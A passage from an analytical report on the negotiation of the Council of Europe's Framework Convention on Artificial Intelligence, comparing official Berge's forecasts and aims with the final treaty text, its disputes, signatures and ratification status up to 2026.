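The committee set up a system for hearing from those outside the Drafting Group. Under the working methods it endorsed in January 2023, a plenary would come before and after each drafting meeting. Observers could comment and propose wording at the first plenary. Within a few days of the drafting meeting, they would receive the new text with an explanation of the changes, and they could respond before and during the next plenary. The Council of Europe said that when the Drafting Group began to hold extra informal meetings that summer, the committee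 let outsiders send written comments on the issues to be discussed, and that the Bureau also met the delegations that were not in the group.

The CAI also continued to admit new observers, who could comment but not draft. It accepted four organisations at the January meeting where it kept the Drafting Group closed. In October, about two weeks after Berge's speeches in Kyoto, it accepted five more, including the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, according to the Council of Europe.

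Commenting was harder in practice than the rules imply. Hoxtell found that observers had little time to respond to each draft. They also struggled to consult their own members because the Drafting Group's documents were classified. Some repeated their written comments in the plenary to make sure delegations acknowledged them.

The Dutch organisation ALLAI says its representative, Catelijne Muller, suggested three new principles at the June 2023 plenary in response to recent chatbots: AI should not manipulate people, people should keep their agency over it, and companies should not experiment on the public by releasing unfinished systems. The Council of Europe reported that the plenary discussed in January 2024 whether to add "human agency" to the article on dignity and autonomy. None of ALLAI's three principles is among the seven that Hoxtell lists from the final text.

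Other efforts may have had more effect. Hoxtell credits civil society groups with helping to secure the treaty's requirement for impact assessments, and with wording on environmental assessments in the accompanying explanatory report. They probably share credit for the requirement, since Schneider's first draft already had a chapter on risk and impact assessment in September 2022. Officials also told Hoxtell that the groups' arguments had influenced governments' negotiating positions, which is plausible but hard to check because the bargaining was private.

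Companies were also excluded from the Drafting Group, but they had less reason to object. According to Hoxtell, they realised early on that the treaty would set general principles for governments to interpret and create no new direct obligations for businesses, so they offered limited input. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among those that took part. Private-sector attendance fell considerably after the consolidated draft appeared in July 2023. Three months later, Berge told the Kyoto forum how much the negotiations needed industry's expertise.

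## From working draft to treaty: his forecasts and claims against the outcome

Berge gave two end dates for the negotiations. In Rome he told the delegates to finish by autumn 2023. In Kyoto that autumn, he said the aim was to conclude by May 2024. The CAI approved the draft on 14 March 2024 and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May, so the negotiations missed the Rome deadline by about six months. They met the Kyoto target, whether Berge meant the committee's work or the formal adoption.

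### Why the talks ran over

The Rome timetable was tight from the start. Ministers formally asked for a binding treaty only on 30 June 2022, and delegates began work on a draft that September, which left them about a year. The negotiations took 18 months, according to the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *Text of first legally binding global instrument to address risks*, 2024).

Some of the delay came from the EU, which had no negotiating mandate in September 2022. Eight civil society organisations accused it of holding up the treaty, according to CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development*. They said the EU was in effect suspending its members' participation while it settled its own, though they accepted that the treaty might overlap with its draft AI Act. The EU had a mandate by the next plenary, in January 2023, so its hesitation affected one plenary and the four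 months after it, and is unlikely to explain the whole overrun.

The committee also had a lot of text to get through. It had completed only one reading by the original deadline, and it finished the second in December 2023. According to the Council of Europe's record, the secretariat told delegates that month that the third reading should start from the committee's own draft, not one by the chair and secretariat, and should end on 14 March. It ended on that date. Berge presumably knew the committee's calendar when he spoke in Kyoto, which probably explains his accuracy there better than foresight does.

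### The last two plenaries

No plenary speech by Berge from early 2024 is known. The appeals to finish came from the director Hanne Juncher and from Schneider.

Juncher told the ninth plenary in January that the negotiations were a priority for the organisation, according to the Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting Report* (2024). She wanted the text ready in March so that ministers could adopt it in the first week of May, at a meeting to mark the organisation's 75th anniversary, but they adopted it slightly later.

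At the tenth plenary, Schneider said that growing pressure on human rights and democracy worldwide made an agreement crucial, and he asked the delegations to be flexible. Juncher said that only a few provisions were still open and that agreement was "well within the reach" of the committee, according to the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting Report* (2024).

In a Council of Europe announcement that week, Secretary General Marija Pejčinović Burić said the text "strikes the right regulatory balance" and would be "open to the world", according to CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe's AI treaty*. Her statement sounds a lot like Berge's remarks in Rome.

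### Three disputes and how they ended

The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December still contained alternative versions of several articles. Three disagreements mattered most for what the treaty would require.

Negotiators had three options for how the treaty would cover private companies. The first applied it to anyone whose AI systems could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The second applied it fully only to public authorities and those acting for them, and asked states to take "appropriate steps" on everyone else. The third covered everyone in principle but let governments deal with companies "progressively". The United States, Canada, Britain and Japan wanted states to be able to exempt private businesses from certain rules, according to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe's AI treaty*. Campaigners called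 on 5 March for the treaty to cover the public and private sectors equally, in ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024).

The final text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), is a compromise. Under Article 3(1)(a), states must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Under Article 3(1)(b), they must also "address risks and impacts" from all other companies, either by applying the treaty's main principles and duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty.

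So every state that joins must address the private sector. But the Explanatory Report, a non-authoritative guide to the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), allows states to meet this duty without new legislation, including through voluntary measures. Berge had told the negotiators in Rome that voluntary rules were not enough.

The December draft had four versions of a national security exemption. Three limited it to "essential" national security interests and applied it only "if" the activities complied with international law. The fourth let each state decide which measures its security required, consistent with its obligations under international law.

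Under Article 3(2) of the treaty, states need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of" their national security interests. The word "essential" no longer appears, and compliance with international law is now an "understanding", whereas three of the drafts made it a condition. The exemption therefore looks wider than in those three drafts. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the treaty's scope, in wording borrowed from the Council of Europe's Statute.

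The exemption has limits. According to the Explanatory Report, the treaty covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers systems with both security and civilian uses when they are used for civilian purposes. Other human rights treaties still apply. But the treaty does not close the gap in Berge's Rome argument about government surveillance.

**"Ensure" or "seek to ensure".** A state that must ensure something has to bring it about, while a state that must seek to ensure it has to make a genuine attempt. The delegations were still debating in January which duties should take which form. They ended up with a mixture:

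| Duty | Draft of December 2023 | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI activities consistent with human rights obligations | "ensure" | "ensure" (Article 4) |
| Prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions | "seek to ensure" | "seek to ensure" (Article 5(1)) |
| Accountability for harm to rights, democracy and the rule of law | Undecided | "ensure" (Article 9) |
| Protect privacy and personal data | Undecided | "ensure" (Article 11) |
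| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Undecided | "seek to ensure" (Article 15(2)) |

The final treaty uses the stronger wording on accountability and privacy. Stronger wording did not always produce a demanding rule, because Article 4 refers back to human rights obligations that states already have.

Other provisions were weakened or dropped between December and March. The December draft would have required states to set up mechanisms for banning uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, whereas Article 16(4) only requires them to "assess the need" for a ban or other measures. The negotiators also dropped a proposed article on protecting whistleblowers, and moved health and the environment from their own article to the preamble. All three provisions were wholly or partly in brackets in December, which means states had not yet agreed to them.

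### Restraint without a level playing field

Berge had asked the committee to regulate only as much as necessary, and the treaty does well by that standard. Under Article 1(2), the measures a state must take depend on how severe and how likely the harm is. States can "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country whose existing laws are sufficient does not need to pass new ones. The Explanatory Report adds that the treaty creates no new human rights and "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI.

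That last point is hard to reconcile with his other aim, a level playing field for developers and users. In its declaration on private companies, Norway has said it will apply the treaty's principles and duties to them, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures", according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU will apply the principles and duties through its AI Act. Competitors could therefore face quite different rules in two countries that both comply with the treaty.

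The treaty sets some common minimum requirements. States cannot opt out of individual articles, apart from a limited reservation for federal states. Within two years of joining, each must report on what it has done (Article 24). Each must also have an independent body with enough powers and resources to oversee compliance (Article 26). These requirements are closer to what Berge had asked for in Moscow than to what he said in his Rome speeches.

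International enforcement is much weaker. The parties will meet as a conference that can make recommendations, and they must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty gives the conference no power to penalise a state and creates no court where individuals could complain, so people would have to rely on the remedies in their own country.

### The objections, and the case for flexibility

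The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, had taken part in the talks as a member of the EU delegation. On 11 March, as the last plenary opened, it warned that the draft could be "a missed opportunity" (EDPS, 2024). It said the provisions were so general and largely declarative that states would inevitably apply them differently. It also recalled that a level playing field had been one of the treaty's main objectives, which was much the same standard Berge had set in Rome.

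The Supervisor also objected to limiting the treaty to public authorities, a concern Article 3(1)(b) partly addressed. It further objected to the lack of "red lines" banning the most dangerous uses of AI, and the final text did not add them. It cited the Council of Europe's biomedicine convention, whose additional protocol prohibits human cloning, as a precedent for red lines. That example also gives some support to the case for a treaty without them, because it shows that states can agree on a general treaty first and add a specific ban later. The AI treaty's preamble allows for further instruments, but states are not obliged to write them.

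The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) protested in a statement at the plenary, after the committee had gone through the text. The secretariat recorded only that ENNHRI had concerns about the draft's contents and "the manner of its examination". The Center for AI and Digital Policy joined the statement, and Equinet, which represents 48 national equality bodies, joined part of it. The next day, Equinet (2024) published its own critical observations and offered its members' help in putting the treaty into practice.

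The networks ENNHRI and Equinet got some of what they wanted. Their *Joint ENNHRI-Equinet Statement to the Council of Europe Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2023) asked for "robust and independent oversight and enforcement". Article 26 meets the request for independence fairly well, at least on paper.

The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, had mixed views on the draft. Its legal affairs committee welcomed it in a report by Ævarsdóttir (2024), *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. On 18 April the Assembly approved its opinion by 66 votes to none. But in that opinion it called the separate approach to private companies "a significant loophole", as quoted in *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. The Assembly argued that states already have a duty, under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights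 and other sources, to protect people from abuses by private actors.

The usual defence of a flexible treaty is that it attracts more states. The Explanatory Report gives a narrower justification, that the parties have different legal systems and that people use AI in very different settings. Hoxtell's finding that negotiators put wide participation first supports the broader defence, and so do the signatures. The United States, Canada, Britain and Japan all pressed for leeway on companies, and all four have signed the treaty with that concession, though nobody can know whether they would have refused a stricter text. None of the four has ratified the treaty, so it does not yet bind them.

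### How global the treaty has become

Berge said in Kyoto that the treaty had "the potential for truly global reach". By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch Treaty Database:

- 15 Council of Europe members outside the EU: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
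- the EU, which signed on behalf of its 27 member states
- five non-European states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

All but four of the Council of Europe's 46 members have signed the treaty or are covered by the EU's signature. The exceptions are Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

Berge's predictions have been less accurate outside Europe. He had predicted that states joining the talks would "most likely" sign. Of the four Latin American countries whose entry into the talks he announced in Kyoto, only Uruguay has signed. Argentina, Costa Rica and Peru have not, nor have Mexico and Australia. No African state has signed, and Japan is the only signatory in East Asia.

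Only the EU has ratified the treaty. It did so on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Under Article 30, the treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members. It needs four more ratifications and, given the October figures, cannot enter into force before February 2027.

Countries that took no part in the negotiations, such as India, Brazil and Ghana, also cannot join yet because the treaty is not in force. Once it is, Article 31 allows them to join only if the Committee of Ministers invites them with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. The Council of Europe's web page on the committee describes the treaty as open for signature by non-member states whether or not they helped to draft it, but Article 30 limits signature by non-member states to those that did.

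It is too early to say that the global ambition has failed. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which Berge took as his model, gained its first party from outside the Council of Europe almost five years after it opened for signature, and the AI treaty has been open for just over two. But the AI treaty lacks the practical reason to join that police co-operation gave the Budapest Convention.

### Berge's speeches in 2025

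With the text settled, Berge turned to getting it ratified. In a speech to parliamentarians in Strasbourg on 9 April 2025, published as *Side-event "Legal certainty and trust in AI"*, he called regulation and innovation "two sides of the same coin", a more optimistic form of his Rome warning against stifling innovation. He asked his audience to "help move the ratification process forward". He also said that countries in the Global South deserved "a real voice" in shaping technology, though few of them had had one in the negotiations.

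His examples had become more concrete than the films he mentioned in Rome. He described a Norwegian man who typed his own name into ChatGPT and read the false claim that he had killed his two sons and was serving 21 years in prison.

Berge said in London on 15 December that the treaty was designed to turn democratic values into "enforceable obligations" (*Parliamentary Conference on Artificial Intelligence organised by PACE*, 2025). That was a generous description, because no one had ratified the treaty at the time and, even in force, it would leave enforcement mostly to national authorities. He correctly counted 17 states and the EU as signatories, but said that four of the states were not members of the Council of Europe when there were already five such states. Neither speech mentions a level playing field or the choice states have over how to treat private companies.

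Berge left office before the treaty he had promoted came into force. His successor took up her duties in September 2026, according to the Council of Europe.
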